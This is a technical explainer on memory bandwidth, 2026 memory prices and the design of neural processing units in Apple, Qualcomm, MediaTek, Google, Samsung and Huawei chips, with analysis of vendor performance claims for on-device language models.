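Once a model is as small as its developers can accept, only more bandwidth can raise the basic decode ceiling. Bandwidth depends on how many wires connect the chip to its memory and how fast each one carries data:

bandwidth = bus width in bits ÷ 8 × transfers per second.

Most of the difference in memory bandwidth between a phone and a Mac Studio comes from the width of the memory bus. Apple's A19 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 17 Pro, has a 64-bit bus that carries 76.8 GB per second, or 9.6 billion transfers per second on each wire. Notebookcheck infers that the Mac Studio's M5 Ultra runs at the same rate but has a 1,024-bit bus, which gives it 16 times the bandwidth. The Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme is in between, with a 192-bit bus running at 9.5 billion transfers per second.

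Phone makers can't simply copy the desktop design, because every extra wire needs its own connections on the chip and the memory, which take up scarce space and power. Even so, the iPhone 18 Pro's bus appears to be wider than its predecessor's. Apple (2026) says its A20 Pro chip has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro, or about 115 GB per second. Just before the launch, iClarified's *A20 Pro Leak Points to 7-Core GPU and 96-Bit Memory Interface* (2026) described diagrams showing a 96-bit bus, exactly 50% wider than before. Apple also moved the memory from on top of the processor to beside it, mainly to improve cooling.

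The extra bandwidth raises the maximum speed of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits from 19 to 29 tokens per second. Apple also doubled the number of NPU cores in the A20 Pro, but for the reasons above, that should help much more with processing prompts than with generating answers. Apple did not announce how much memory the phone has, so it is less clear how large a model it can hold.

The alternative to a wider bus is faster memory. Phones and thin laptops mostly use LPDDR, a low-power type of memory. The current chips compared above use LPDDR5X. The next generation, LPDDR6, moves more data per second, which is useful in a phone with no room for many more wires.

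Reports disagree about which type of memory the iPhone 18 Pro uses. MacRumors expected LPDDR5X and predicted a bandwidth of about 85 GB per second, well below what Apple later announced. *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026) mentions reports of LPDDR6. The 96-bit bus would account for the whole increase in bandwidth without faster memory, so the bandwidth figure alone is not evidence of LPDDR6.

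### Memory prices in 2026

These improvements came as memory was getting much more expensive. The price of DRAM, the type of chip used for main memory, rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than 50% in the second, according to TechSpot. Together, those increases nearly tripled the price. The main cause was AI data centers, whose accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A silicon wafer used for HBM can't also be used for laptop memory. The research firm IDC called this a structural shift in production rather than a normal industry cycle.

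The shortage affected large-memory computers most. TechSpot reports that Apple stopped selling its largest memory options early in 2026 and struggled to keep some MacBooks in stock. The 512 GB Mac Studio returned in August, but Apple did not plan to ship it until late October. It starts at $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The memory upgrade alone costs $15,500, 3.9 times its 2025 price. That is about $37 for each gigabyte above the standard 96 GB, so the 35 GB that a 70-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits costs about $1,300.

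Cheaper computers still come with modest memory. The M6 Mac mini costs $899 with 16 GB, the same amount as the Snapdragon phones in the first table, so it can't comfortably hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits either. Microsoft, Asus and MSI were among the companies that raised hardware prices in 2026. For laptops, the clearest effects were higher prices and shortages. There is less evidence that manufacturers reduced the memory in standard models.

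For phones, the evidence is more about the type of memory than the amount. Before Qualcomm's launch in September 2026, leaks suggested that only the more expensive of its two new flagship chips, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 Pro, would support LPDDR6. TweakTown's *Qualcomm's next-gen Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 Pro rumor* said the standard chip would use LPDDR5 to keep costs down during the shortage. If so, phones with the standard chip would decode more slowly, even with the same NPU and the same amount of memory.

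## The Apple Neural Engine

Ordinary apps can use the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU, only through Apple's software, which automatically assigns work to the engine, the GPU or the CPU. For the study that supplied the M1 figures in earlier sections, Bryngelson bypassed Apple's public software, reverse-engineered the compiler, driver and firmware, and ran test networks directly on the engine.

The study decodes the compiler's settings for chips from the A11 to the A18 and from the M1 to the M5, but Bryngelson tested only a few. The abstract lists the M1 and M5, and a later chapter adds results from an M2. Everything about the M3, the M4 and the iPhone chips comes from Apple's software. That evidence seems fairly reliable, since ten predictions Bryngelson drew from the compiler's tables all held on a real M5, but the speed and energy figures come from Macs. *Appendix E. Provenance*, part of an earlier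 edition of the study, marks the main comparison with the GPU as an M1 measurement. The introduction specifies an M1 Max, a laptop chip whose GPU is much larger than a phone's.

### FP16 arithmetic and two core counts

The engine multiplies FP16 numbers and adds the products in a wider register with roughly the precision of a 32-bit number. FP16 keeps only 11 significant binary digits. Above 2,048, it can represent only every second whole number, so an FP16 running total that grew by 1 each time would get stuck there. Bryngelson had the engine add 16,000 ones and got exactly 16,000.

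The inputs still have only 16 bits, which causes errors when large numbers nearly cancel. For example, FP16 values near 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so 1,000.3 − 1,000.1 becomes 1,000.5 − 1,000.0, which gives 0.5 instead of 0.2. A more precise running total can't recover the detail lost when the inputs were rounded. This problem is rare in image networks but does occur in language models. Bryngelson measured an error of about 3% in a language model's down-projection, one of the matrix multiplications in each layer. That was enough to change which token the model ranked first, so the test decoder ran that step at higher precision on another processor.

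Apple advertises 16 Neural Engine cores for the M1, but its compiler divides work among 4 on the base M1, 8 on the M1 Pro and Max, and 16 on the M5. The firmware is also evidence for the lower count, because it controls four compute blocks that can each switch on separately. In a test that brought these blocks into use one at a time, power rose by about 10 milliwatts for each. The advertised count is therefore a poor guide to speed, particularly across generations.

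### What limits the engine on the M1

For the M1 generation, Bryngelson gives a peak of about 12 trillion FP16 operations per second (12 TFLOP/s) and a memory bandwidth of about 85 GB per second. Together they set a ceiling for any layer:

layer speed ≤ the smaller of peak compute and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth).

At 12 trillion operations and 85 billion bytes per second, the Neural Engine can perform about 141 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Work that needs fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. A convolution with a 3 × 3 grid of weights and 256 channels performs 466 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits it. Decode with 16-bit weights performs two operations for each two-byte weight, or one per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it to 0.085 TFLOP/s, less than 1% of the peak.

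The 12 TFLOP/s figure is a best case. Bryngelson measured how much time each additional matrix multiplication added to a single program, which excludes the program's fixed startup time. A chain of eight multiplications, timed from start to finish, ran at 8.1 TFLOP/s and sustained that rate for three and a half minutes at about 5.5 watts. One large multiplication reached only 4.8 TFLOP/s.

Part of the difference comes from the M1's 2 MB working-set threshold, which applies to the largest single input, set of weights or output, not their total. A chain of multiplications that reached 12 TFLOP/s with 1 MB of activations fell to about 4.8 TFLOP/s when the activations outgrew the on-chip memory. Crossing the threshold doesn't always reduce speed. In another test, speed rose when the weights grew past roughly 2.3 MB and the compiler began to tile them and use double buffering.

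The last limit is the dispatch floor, a minimum of about 0.23 milliseconds for any job. A program with 32 small convolution layers took about as long as a program with one, but language models benefit less from this grouping if software dispatches their steps separately. Bryngelson estimates that each token needs 40 to 50 dispatches, which take 9 to 12 milliseconds. This limits decode to 87 to 109 tokens per second, not counting the time to read weights.

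TinyLlama, a small language model, ran at 35 tokens per second with part of the work done on the engine. Switching to 8-bit weights didn't make Bryngelson's decoder any faster, and the study attributes this to dispatch overhead. If that test ran on an M1, another possible explanation is that the M1 expands 8-bit weights to 16 bits in main memory before the engine reads them, so the engine has just as much data to load.

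### Where the engine beats the GPU

The engine was 3.8 times as fast and nine times as energy-efficient as the GPU on the convolution, but that is a favorable case. The table compares it with other workloads from the same study. Values above 1 favor the engine.

| Workload | Speed relative to GPU | Energy efficiency relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One 3 × 3 convolution, 256 channels (M1) | 3.8 | 9 |
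| One 3 × 3 convolution, 64 channels (M1) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions in a row (M1) | 2 | 14.5 |
| Sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions in a row (M5) | 4.2 | 13 |
| Large matrix multiplication (M1) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Decode, 16 sequences at once | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The engine loses most of its lead when the convolution has a quarter as many channels, because there is then too little computation to offset the dispatch floor. On the large matrix multiplication, the GPU is twice as fast but draws 32.5 watts, compared with 4.4 watts for the engine. The engine is therefore a good choice for background work on a laptop, where saving energy matters more than finishing quickly. The ratio could be quite different on a phone, whose smaller GPU would draw much less power.

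The engine loses most clearly to the GPU in decode, where the GPU was 2.7 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the energy. One reason is that the GPU can read memory faster. On an M5-generation Mac, Bryngelson measured about 230 GB per second for the GPU and at most 145 GB per second for weights going to the engine. The engine also loses time on its many separate dispatches. Bryngelson recommends using the engine for prefill and the GPU for decode.

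When idle, the engine switches off completely and draws almost no power, but it is slow to wake. On the M1, the first job after a five-second pause took about 260 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the same job in continuous use. A video call never pauses long enough for this to matter, but a feature that runs once a minute would be delayed every time.

### The dispute over the M4's 38 TOPS

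Apple rates the M4's engine at 38 TOPS. A developer named Singh, writing as maderix in *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, tested that rating on an M4 Mac mini. Long chains of operations reached about 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, half the advertised figure. The same operations ran at almost the same speed in INT8. Singh concluded that the engine converts 8-bit weights to FP16 before multiplying, and that Apple arrived at 38 TOPS by doubling the FP16 rate, because the industry normally counts INT8 as twice as fast.

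*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) also gives 19 TFLOP/s for the M4 Max. It credits the figure to maderix, so it is weaker support than a separate measurement would be, though it reports that its own experiments confirmed the hardware figures it lists.

Despite these results, 38 TOPS is plausible for a network that uses 8-bit numbers throughout. According to Bryngelson, the engine can do two 8-bit multiplications in place of one, but only when both the weights and the activations are 8-bit. The compiler's usual INT8 setting changes only the weights, and with that setting Bryngelson, like maderix, found speeds within a few percent of FP16. In a different test on the M1, an INT8 convolution ran 1.4 times as fast as in FP16, and the speedup approached two times for larger jobs. The same speedup on the M4 would give 27 to 38 TOPS, but Bryngelson didn't test an M4, so the evidence for the full 38 is indirect.

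Even if Apple's figure is correct, it can mislead anyone comparing generations. Apple rated the M1 at 11 TOPS. Bryngelson treats that as an INT8 figure, which would put the FP16 peak at about 5.5 TFLOP/s. But the M1 sustained 8.1 TFLOP/s in the study's test, so the 11 TOPS probably referred to FP16. If so, peak FP16 throughput rose from 11 TFLOP/s on the M1 to 19 on the M4, an increase of about 70% rather than the 245% that the advertised figures suggest.

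The M4's Neural Engine appears to be very efficient. maderix measured 2.8 watts at peak load and calculated 6.6 TFLOP/s per watt. But the article's claim that this is 80 times the efficiency of Nvidia's A100 data-center chip can't be right. The article also says the A100 has 50 times the engine's throughput, which would require about 12 kilowatts at the efficiency it lists for the A100, far more than one chip can draw.

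### Why the on-chip memory figures differ

Bryngelson and maderix seem to disagree about on-chip memory. Bryngelson gives 2 MB for the M1 and 4.72 MB for the M5, while maderix gives roughly 32 MB for the M4. It would be strange for the M4 to have nearly seven times as much as the M5, which succeeded it.

The figures measure different things. Bryngelson read the 2 MB limit from the compiler's table for the M1, where it determines whether a single block of data can stay on the chip, and confirmed it by counting the bytes moved to and from main memory. maderix multiplied square matrices of increasing size and looked for a drop in speed. With matrices 2,048 numbers on a side, the two inputs and the output took up 8 MB each in FP16, or 24 MB in total, and the multiplication ran at 5.7 TFLOP/s. At 4,096 on a side, the total was 96 MB and the speed fell to 4.0 TFLOP/s.

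A drop between 24 MB and 96 MB is consistent with a 32 MB memory, but also with many other sizes. It also doesn't show that all 24 MB were on the chip at once, because a compiler can tile large matrices. A larger cache shared with other processors could produce a gradual drop like the one maderix describes. Bryngelson's method is more direct, so the M1 and M5 figures are more reliable, but the M4's limit remains uncertain. A developer who planned around 32 MB could choose blocks of data several times too large to stay on the chip.

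### Training on hardware sold for inference

Apple offers the engine for inference, and its compiler has no operations for training. Training repeats three steps: run the model on some examples, work backward from the error to find how each weight should change, and update the weights. The last step is a problem because Apple's compiler normally builds the weights into the program as constants, so changing even one weight requires recompiling.

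Kumaresan built Orion, an open-source system that trains small language models on the Apple Neural Engine. Its test model has 110 million parameters and learns from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The engine runs the forward pass and part of the backward pass. The CPU calculates how each weight should change and updates it.

Orion's first version recompiled 60 programs after every update, which took about 4.2 seconds and accounted for 84% of the training time. It also had to restart after every step, because the compiler stopped working after about 119 compilations. The second version unloads the compiled programs, changes the weight files on disk and reloads the programs without compiling them again. This cut the delay to 494 milliseconds and made training 3.8 times as fast. On an M4 Max, 1,000 steps took 22 minutes.

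That is 1.3 seconds per step, so reloading still takes more than a third of the time. If reloading time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 3-billion-parameter model would need about 13 seconds per step for reloading alone. Orion shows that the engine can train a model, but at this scale it is not a practical alternative to a GPU.

Bryngelson passed the weights to the engine as inputs instead of constants, so an update only had to write new values to memory. The backward pass used ordinary inference operations to calculate the changes to the weights. After 300 steps, a small network recognized 90.8% of handwritten digits when trained this way on the M1 and 90.7% when trained on the M5. Orion similarly passes adapters as inputs, so it can swap them without recompiling.

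Both projects depend on private interfaces, which Apple doesn't support and can change in any update. The projects are useful for research, but an app that relied on them could stop working without warning.

### Matrix units in the GPU

Language models on Macs normally run on the GPU, which already suited decode but had room to improve in prefill. In the M5, introduced in October 2025, Apple added a matrix unit called a Neural Accelerator to each of the GPU's ten cores. The company says this gives more than four times the M4's peak GPU compute for AI and makes existing GPU-based AI programs run much faster.

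Putting all the extra circuitry into the Neural Engine would have helped these programs less, because a model that runs both phases on the GPU can keep its KV cache in one place and doesn't have to fit the engine's fixed plans. On the M5, Bryngelson measured 30.9 TFLOP/s for large matrix multiplications on the GPU and about 10 on the engine. The GPU is therefore ahead in peak arithmetic as well as memory bandwidth, which weakens the case for splitting a language model between the two, although the engine still uses less energy.

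Apple (2026) makes much the same division in its announcement of the M6 and M5 Ultra. It says the M6's GPU accelerators speed up prompt processing for language models, and describes the M5 Ultra's Neural Engine as an energy-efficient way to run Apple's own AI features.

### The M6 and the A20 Pro

The M6 doubles peak NPU performance with what Apple calls a Dual 16-core Neural Engine. Apple says its software can use both halves at once. The GPU changed less. Its peak compute for AI is nearly 30% higher than the M5's, and about two thirds of that increase comes from having 12 cores instead of 10. A language model running on the GPU should process prompts up to about 30% faster than on the M5. The chip supports up to 32 GB of memory, enough for a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

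The A20 Pro's Neural Engine has 32 cores, twice the 16 that Notebookcheck lists for the A19 Pro, and Apple claims double the AI processing power. Apple gave no TOPS figure in its A20 Pro or M6 announcements and did not specify which number format the doubling refers to.

The A20 Pro also has neural accelerators in its CPU, in all six cores according to TechSpot. Apple doesn't explain why in its announcement, but a likely reason is that a CPU can finish small jobs faster than the Neural Engine. Bryngelson found that the CPU finished a small matrix multiplication in 0.026 milliseconds, about a ninth of the minimum time the M1's engine needs for any job.

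For the same reason, doubling the engine won't make every task twice as fast. If dispatch and computation each take 0.23 milliseconds, doubling the compute reduces the total from 0.46 to about 0.35 milliseconds, a speedup of only a third. Long jobs gain more if the chip doesn't overheat. Apple says the A20 Pro's new packaging and larger vapor chamber, which spreads heat away from the chip, improve sustained performance by up to 40%. That figure is for the whole phone, so it doesn't show how long the Neural Engine can run at full speed.

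## NPUs in Android phones: Qualcomm, MediaTek, Google and others

Apple designs its phones, chips and operating system together. Most Android phone makers buy their chips, so an Android app has to support several unrelated NPU designs, sometimes within one product line. According to Qualcomm (2026), its Snapdragon chip powers every Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, but powers the S26 and S26+ only in some regions. Elsewhere, those two phones use Samsung's own Exynos chip.

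### How Hexagon grew from a signal processor

Qualcomm's NPU, Hexagon, began in the 2000s as a digital signal processor (DSP), a processor for streams of sound and radio samples. A typical DSP task is smoothing a noisy recording by multiplying each sample and its neighbors by weights and adding the results. A neural-network layer does the same kind of arithmetic on much longer lists of numbers, so Qualcomm could turn the DSP into an NPU by adding wider arithmetic units.

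In 2015, the Snapdragon 820 added Hexagon Vector eXtensions (HVX), which process 1,024 bits at once, or 128 8-bit numbers. The Snapdragon 855 added a separate unit for matrix multiplication. Qualcomm calls this unit the Tensor Accelerator in its specifications for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, its flagship phone chip of 2025, but programmers usually call it Hexagon Matrix eXtensions (HMX). The *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists 12 scalar units, 8 vector units and 1 accelerator, presumably the matrix unit.

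Hexagon's scalar units run ordinary instructions, including loops and branches, and start tasks on the other units. Hexagon is therefore more flexible than Apple's Neural Engine, which steps through a fixed series of operations. When ONNX Runtime rejects a model with loops on a Qualcomm NPU, the restriction comes from the software rather than the processor.

The vector and matrix units share a scratchpad called vector tightly coupled memory (VTCM), which saves energy when one unit uses the other's results. For example, if 128 tokens pass through a layer with 4,096 outputs, the results take up 1 MB in FP16. Based on energy figures from Das and colleagues, writing them to main memory and reading them back would use roughly 80 to 420 microjoules, compared with about 10 through a scratchpad.

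*Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* describes the matrix unit's FP16 format. The unit works on tiles of 32 × 32 numbers and needs the rows in a specific shuffled order, so it can't directly use data in the CPU's normal layout. Software can rearrange the weights once and store the result, but it has to rearrange activations each time because they are always new.

The tile size also helps explain why text generation suits Hexagon poorly. During decode, a single token fills one row of a 32-row tile, and the other 31 are padding. The same study filled those rows by using a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated passes. With blocks of 32 tokens, the matrix unit has a full tile to work on, at least until most of the blanks are filled. The system generated text up to 3.9 times as fast as a conventional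 model of the same size, but working in blocks reduced accuracy. The model solved 32.5% of 200 school math problems, compared with 39% when it reprocessed the whole text at every step.

That study used a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Elite, the flagship before the Gen 5. The Gen 5 brief lists 64-bit memory virtualization, which could let Hexagon address more main memory at once. A 32-bit address can reach only about 4.3 GB, barely enough for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

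### The September 2026 redesign

Qualcomm described its next NPU on September 10, 2026, before naming the chips that would use it. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* emphasizes a new compute unit called the Element Accelerator and 50% more shared memory. The company also claims up to 50% faster prefill for models with INT4 weights.

Qualcomm says the Element Accelerator speeds up transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, but gives few details. La Rocco, in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6*, explains that it handles elementwise operations, which treat each number in a list independently, as when adding two lists number by number or setting negative numbers to zero. Earlier chips ran these operations on general-purpose units.

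The new Element Accelerator addresses a weakness of mobile NPUs. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* found that they were much less efficient at vector-style work than at multiplying full tiles, which is consistent with the slow normalization that *EdgeFlow* measured. How much the accelerator helps depends on how much time those steps took before. A 50% gain in prefill speed cuts prefill time by a third. Even if the accelerator made the operations it took over instantaneous, it could produce that gain alone only if they had taken at least a third of the prefill time. More likely, several changes contributed.

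The baseline for the prefill claim is the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, according to ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Talks Next-Gen Oryon CPU, Adreno GPU, and Hexagon NPU*. The benefit would be most noticeable with long prompts. Cai and colleagues measured a prefill rate of about 1,460 tokens per second on an earlier Snapdragon. At that rate, a 32,000-token prompt would take about 22 seconds, and a 50% faster NPU would take about 15. Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026) warns that the 50% figure applies only to INT4 models, not to AI performance generally.

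Qualcomm disclosed the 50% increase in shared memory but not the total size. It says the larger memory keeps more of a model's data on the chip, which speeds up token generation. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is small. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has 1.5 GB of weights. If the shared memory grew from 8 MB to 12 MB, more than 99% of those weights would still have to come from main memory for every token.

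The KV cache doesn't fit in the scratchpad either. In a model shaped like Apple's 2024 on-device model, each layer stores about 4 KB per token, so 12 MB could hold one layer's cache for about 3,000 tokens, up from 2,000 with 8 MB. At the new NPU's maximum context of 32,000 tokens, one layer's cache would take up about 130 MB. The extra space is more useful in prefill, where larger tiles let the NPU reuse each weight more often.

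The Gen 5 brief already lists the supported number formats, which range from INT2 to FP16: INT2, INT4, INT8, INT16, FP8 and FP16. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format that covers a wider range of values than INT8 but spaces the large ones further apart. Support for INT2 means the NPU can use weights as small as those in Apple's 2-bit model, but, as with 4-bit weights, it doesn't guarantee faster multiplication.

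### Two chips, and what independent tests cover

Qualcomm launched the redesigned NPU on September 22 in two chips, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and the more expensive Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6, which earlier leaks called the Pro. *I compared Qualcomm's new Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 chips* (Triggs, 2026) found that both have the Element Accelerator and support 32,000-token contexts, but only the Extreme has the extra NPU memory. Qualcomm claims support for 30-billion-parameter models only on the Extreme. The prefill figure dates from before the launch, when Qualcomm was describing a single platform with the larger memory, so it may not apply to the standard chip.

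The Extreme also has matrix units in its GPU, as Apple's M5 does. They are mainly for sharpening game graphics and generating extra frames, but they can also do other AI work. The Extreme supports both LPDDR5X and LPDDR6 main memory, according to de Looper (2026), in *I Tested The Newest Snapdragon Chip*. According to the leaks, the standard chip would not support LPDDR6. Triggs (2026), in *3 ways the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 is actually worse*, suggests otherwise, giving a move to LPDDR6 as a possible reason the standard chip can do without the GPU's dedicated memory.

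Both chips have two much smaller NPUs in a separate block, the Sensing Hub, which detects voice commands and handles similar background tasks. These NPUs can run models of up to 200 million parameters, or about 100 MB at 4 bits per parameter. They can stay on all day while Hexagon is in sleep mode. Qualcomm claims they are 85% faster and 20% more efficient than their predecessors.

Qualcomm claims 35% more performance and 33% more performance per watt for the Extreme's main NPU. If both figures describe the same workload, the NPU uses only about 2% more power at full speed (1.35 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.02). The equivalent claims for the Gen 5 were 37% and 16%, which implied about 18% more power. By these figures, the 2026 redesign improved efficiency more than the previous one did, which matters because a phone has to get rid of its own heat.

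The first independent tests covered the CPU and GPU, so they don't settle whether the NPU claims are right. Triggs (2026), in *Just how fast is the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6?*, tested Qualcomm's reference phone, a demonstration device that isn't on sale. A single CPU core was 10% faster than on the Gen 5 reference phone, while Qualcomm claimed a 13% gain in CPU performance. Graphics were 19% faster in a conventional test and 26% faster with ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light. Qualcomm claimed 44%, but its figure may depend partly on the GPU's new matrix units, whose upscaling features the tests didn't use. The NPU claims could be similarly hard to reproduce with ordinary software.

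Retail phones may also perform differently from the reference device. In *I tested the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and Extreme*, Triggs (2026) found that a phone's cooling and its manufacturer's tuning can strongly affect results with the new chips. A benchmark of one Snapdragon phone is therefore a weak guide to how another with the same NPU will perform.

### MediaTek's compute-in-memory NPU

MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, announced in September 2025, has two NPUs. The main one, the NPU 990, has the usual matrix units, vector units and scratchpad. MediaTek says it doubles the previous generation's integer and floating-point compute, generates text twice as fast with a 3-billion-parameter model and handles contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The second, a smaller "super efficient" NPU for models that run continuously, uses compute-in-memory.

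A conventional NPU reads each weight from its scratchpad and sends it to a separate MAC unit. A compute-in-memory design builds the arithmetic circuits into the memory array, beside the cells that hold the weights. Inputs pass through the array, where the circuits multiply them by the weights and add the results, so the weights don't have to move.

Compute-in-memory saves much energy only if the model fits in the array. For a language model that has to load its weights from main memory for every token, removing the scratchpad read would save at most about 11% of the energy used to move weights, according to figures from Das and colleagues. For a small speech detector whose weights never leave the chip, that read uses most of this energy. This is probably why MediaTek put compute-in-memory in a separate NPU for small, always-on models instead of rebuilding the main one.

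MediaTek also advertises support for BitNet, a method from Microsoft researchers that limits every weight to −1, 0 or 1. Each weight then needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 3 billion weights take up about 0.6 GB. The method also removes most multiplication. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 1, −1 and 0, the processor adds the first input, subtracts the second and skips the third, which gives 1. MediaTek claims BitNet reduces power consumption by up to 33%. However, developers normally have to train a model with these restricted weights from the start, and few widely used models are available in that form.

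The phone maker, rather than MediaTek, chooses which models to install. Vivo, which uses Dimensity chips in its X series, developed its own model, BlueLM, with about 3 billion parameters. Vivo's researchers described a version for the Dimensity 9300 that combines a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a 400-million-parameter image encoder.

### Google's Tensor and Gemini Nano

Google calls the NPU in its Pixel phones a TPU, the same name it uses for its data-center chips. It publishes much less about the phone version, and gives no MAC count, memory size or list of number formats for the Tensor G5, which appeared in the Pixel 10 in August 2025. Google designs the chip alongside Gemini Nano, the model that will run on it.

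Gemini Nano first shipped in December 2023 on the Pixel 8 Pro, where it summarized recordings and suggested replies to messages. Google described two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, their weights take up about 0.9 GB and 1.6 GB. Google trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. If the next word in a sentence is "rain", ordinary training treats only "rain" as correct. Distillation trains the small model to match the larger model's probabilities, which might be 70% for "rain" and 25% for "snow", so it also learns that "snow" was reasonable.

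On Android, apps use Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore, which keeps one copy of the model for all of them. If three apps each loaded their own 3.25-billion-parameter model, the weights would take up nearly 5 GB. AICore also lets Gemini Nano run on phones that have other companies' chips instead of Google's TPU, including some Samsung Galaxy models.

With the Tensor G5, Google introduced a newer Gemini Nano that uses two techniques also found in Gemma 3n, the company's open-weight model for phones. The first, per-layer embeddings, moves many of the parameters into lookup tables. A normal layer multiplies its input by all its weights, but a lookup reads only the row for the current token, so the tables can stay outside the accelerator's memory. The smaller version of Gemma 3n has about 5 billion parameters but needs roughly as much accelerator memory as a conventional model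 with 2 billion. The second technique, Matryoshka Transformer or MatFormer, trains a smaller model inside a larger one. The phone can use the smaller model for easy tasks without storing a second set of weights.

Google says the G5's TPU is up to 60% more powerful than its predecessor, and that the new Gemini Nano runs 2.6 times as fast and twice as efficiently. If speed rose in proportion to peak compute, the TPU would account for a factor of 1.6, so the remaining factor of about 1.6 must come from changes to the model, software or memory use. That supports Google's case for designing the chip and model together, though both figures come from Google. The model's context window also grew, from about 12,000 tokens on the Pixel 9 to 32,000.

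### Samsung's large and small engines

Samsung publishes more about its NPUs than most of its competitors do. At a chip conference in 2025, its engineers described the NPU in the Exynos 2400, the chip in some Galaxy S24 phones. The NPU has two large matrix engines with 8,192 MAC units each, two small ones with 512 each, and four vector engines, all sharing 6 MB of scratchpad memory. The total of 17,408 MAC units matches the "17K" in Samsung's marketing.

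The two engine sizes suit different layers. A layer with many channels can keep thousands of MAC units busy, but one with few channels would leave most of a large engine idle. Running such a layer on a small engine wastes less capacity and leaves the large engines free for other work.

Samsung lists 24K MAC units and 59 TOPS for the next chip, the Exynos 2500. By the standard formula, these figures imply a clock rate of about 1.2 GHz, which is plausible for a phone, so the TOPS figure probably doesn't count skipped multiplications. The Exynos 2600, used in some Galaxy S26 phones, has 32K units, which would raise the peak by a third, to about 79 TOPS, at the same clock rate. Samsung claims a 113% gain in generative AI performance, most of which would have to come from something other than the extra MAC units, such as a higher clock rate, better memory use or improved software.

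Galaxy phones run both Gemini Nano and Samsung's own models. Samsung sells the S26 with either an Exynos or a Snapdragon chip, so it has to prepare each on-device feature for two NPUs with different compilers and data layouts.

### Huawei's Da Vinci cores

Huawei's first phone NPU, in the Kirin 970, used a design licensed from the Chinese company Cambricon. In 2019, Huawei switched to its own architecture, Da Vinci, which it also uses in its Ascend data-center chips. Each Da Vinci core has a scalar unit, a vector unit and a matrix unit that Huawei calls a cube, with separate on-chip buffers to supply them.

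The cube gets its name from the three dimensions of a matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 16 × 16 matrices produces 256 results, each of which needs 16 multiplications, or 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 in total. A full-size Da Vinci core does all of these at once in FP16, or twice as many in INT8. Phone chips use smaller versions. The Kirin 990 5G had two larger cores for demanding tasks and a tiny one for jobs such as checking whether a face is in front of the camera. Huawei said the tiny core used as little as 1/24 of the power of a large one for face recognition.

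Huawei's phone and data center NPUs share an architecture, so its engineers can reuse methods and some software between them. The NPUs aren't interchangeable, however, because a phone core has smaller buffers and far less memory bandwidth.

US export controls cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer, TSMC, in 2020. Its Kirin chips returned in 2023 with the Mate 60, but Huawei has disclosed much less about their NPUs than it did about earlier ones. Its phone assistant, Celia, uses models from Huawei's Pangu family. It is unclear how much of Celia's processing runs on the NPU rather than in Huawei's cloud.

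### Disclosed figures and the problem with TOPS rankings

The table compares chips introduced between August 2025 and September 2026, plus the Kirin 990 5G from 2019, which is included because Huawei described its NPU in more detail than those of its later phone chips. The performance gains are all company claims.

| NPU | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Hexagon (Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6) | Types of compute unit; INT2 to FP16; 50% more shared memory; 35% faster | TOPS; MAC count; size of shared memory |
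| MediaTek NPU 990 (Dimensity 9500) | Separate compute-in-memory NPU; BitNet support; twice the compute | TOPS; MAC count; size of the compute-in-memory array |
| Google TPU (Tensor G5) | Up to 60% more compute; 2.6 times the speed with Gemini Nano | TOPS; MAC count; memory size; number formats |
| Samsung NPU (Exynos 2600) | 32K MAC units; 113% faster generative AI | Workload and number format behind the 113% |
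| Huawei Da Vinci (Kirin 990 5G) | Two large cores and one tiny core; FP16 and INT8 | Comparable details for recent Kirin chips |

Most of these companies publish no TOPS figure for their flagship phone chips, so a ranking would have too few entries to be useful. The available figures are also hard to compare because companies may be counting different operations. Apple gives 38 TOPS for the M4, which it uses in Macs, and this corresponds to about 19 trillion operations per second in FP16. Samsung's headline figure for the Exynos 2500 is 59 TOPS, with no number format stated, so the two figures don't establish that the phone chip has the faster NPU.

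Percentage gains can't replace the missing TOPS figures, because each company measures from its own previous chip. A 35% gain on a 60 TOPS NPU gives 81 TOPS, while a 100% gain on a 30 TOPS NPU gives only 60. The companies also measure different things. Google's 60% refers to how much more powerful its TPU is, MediaTek's doubling of text speed applies to a 3-billion-parameter model, and Qualcomm's 50% applies to prefill with INT4 weights. Even a complete set of TOPS figures in the same format would be a poor guide to decode speed, which depends mainly on memory.

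## NPUs in Windows laptops and their rivals

Microsoft has influenced laptop NPUs more than any chip maker has, mainly by setting a minimum performance requirement. Its Copilot+ PC label, launched in June 2024, required an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, along with 16 GB of memory and solid-state storage. Microsoft doesn't specify a number format in its developer guidance, but chip makers use INT8 figures to meet the requirement.

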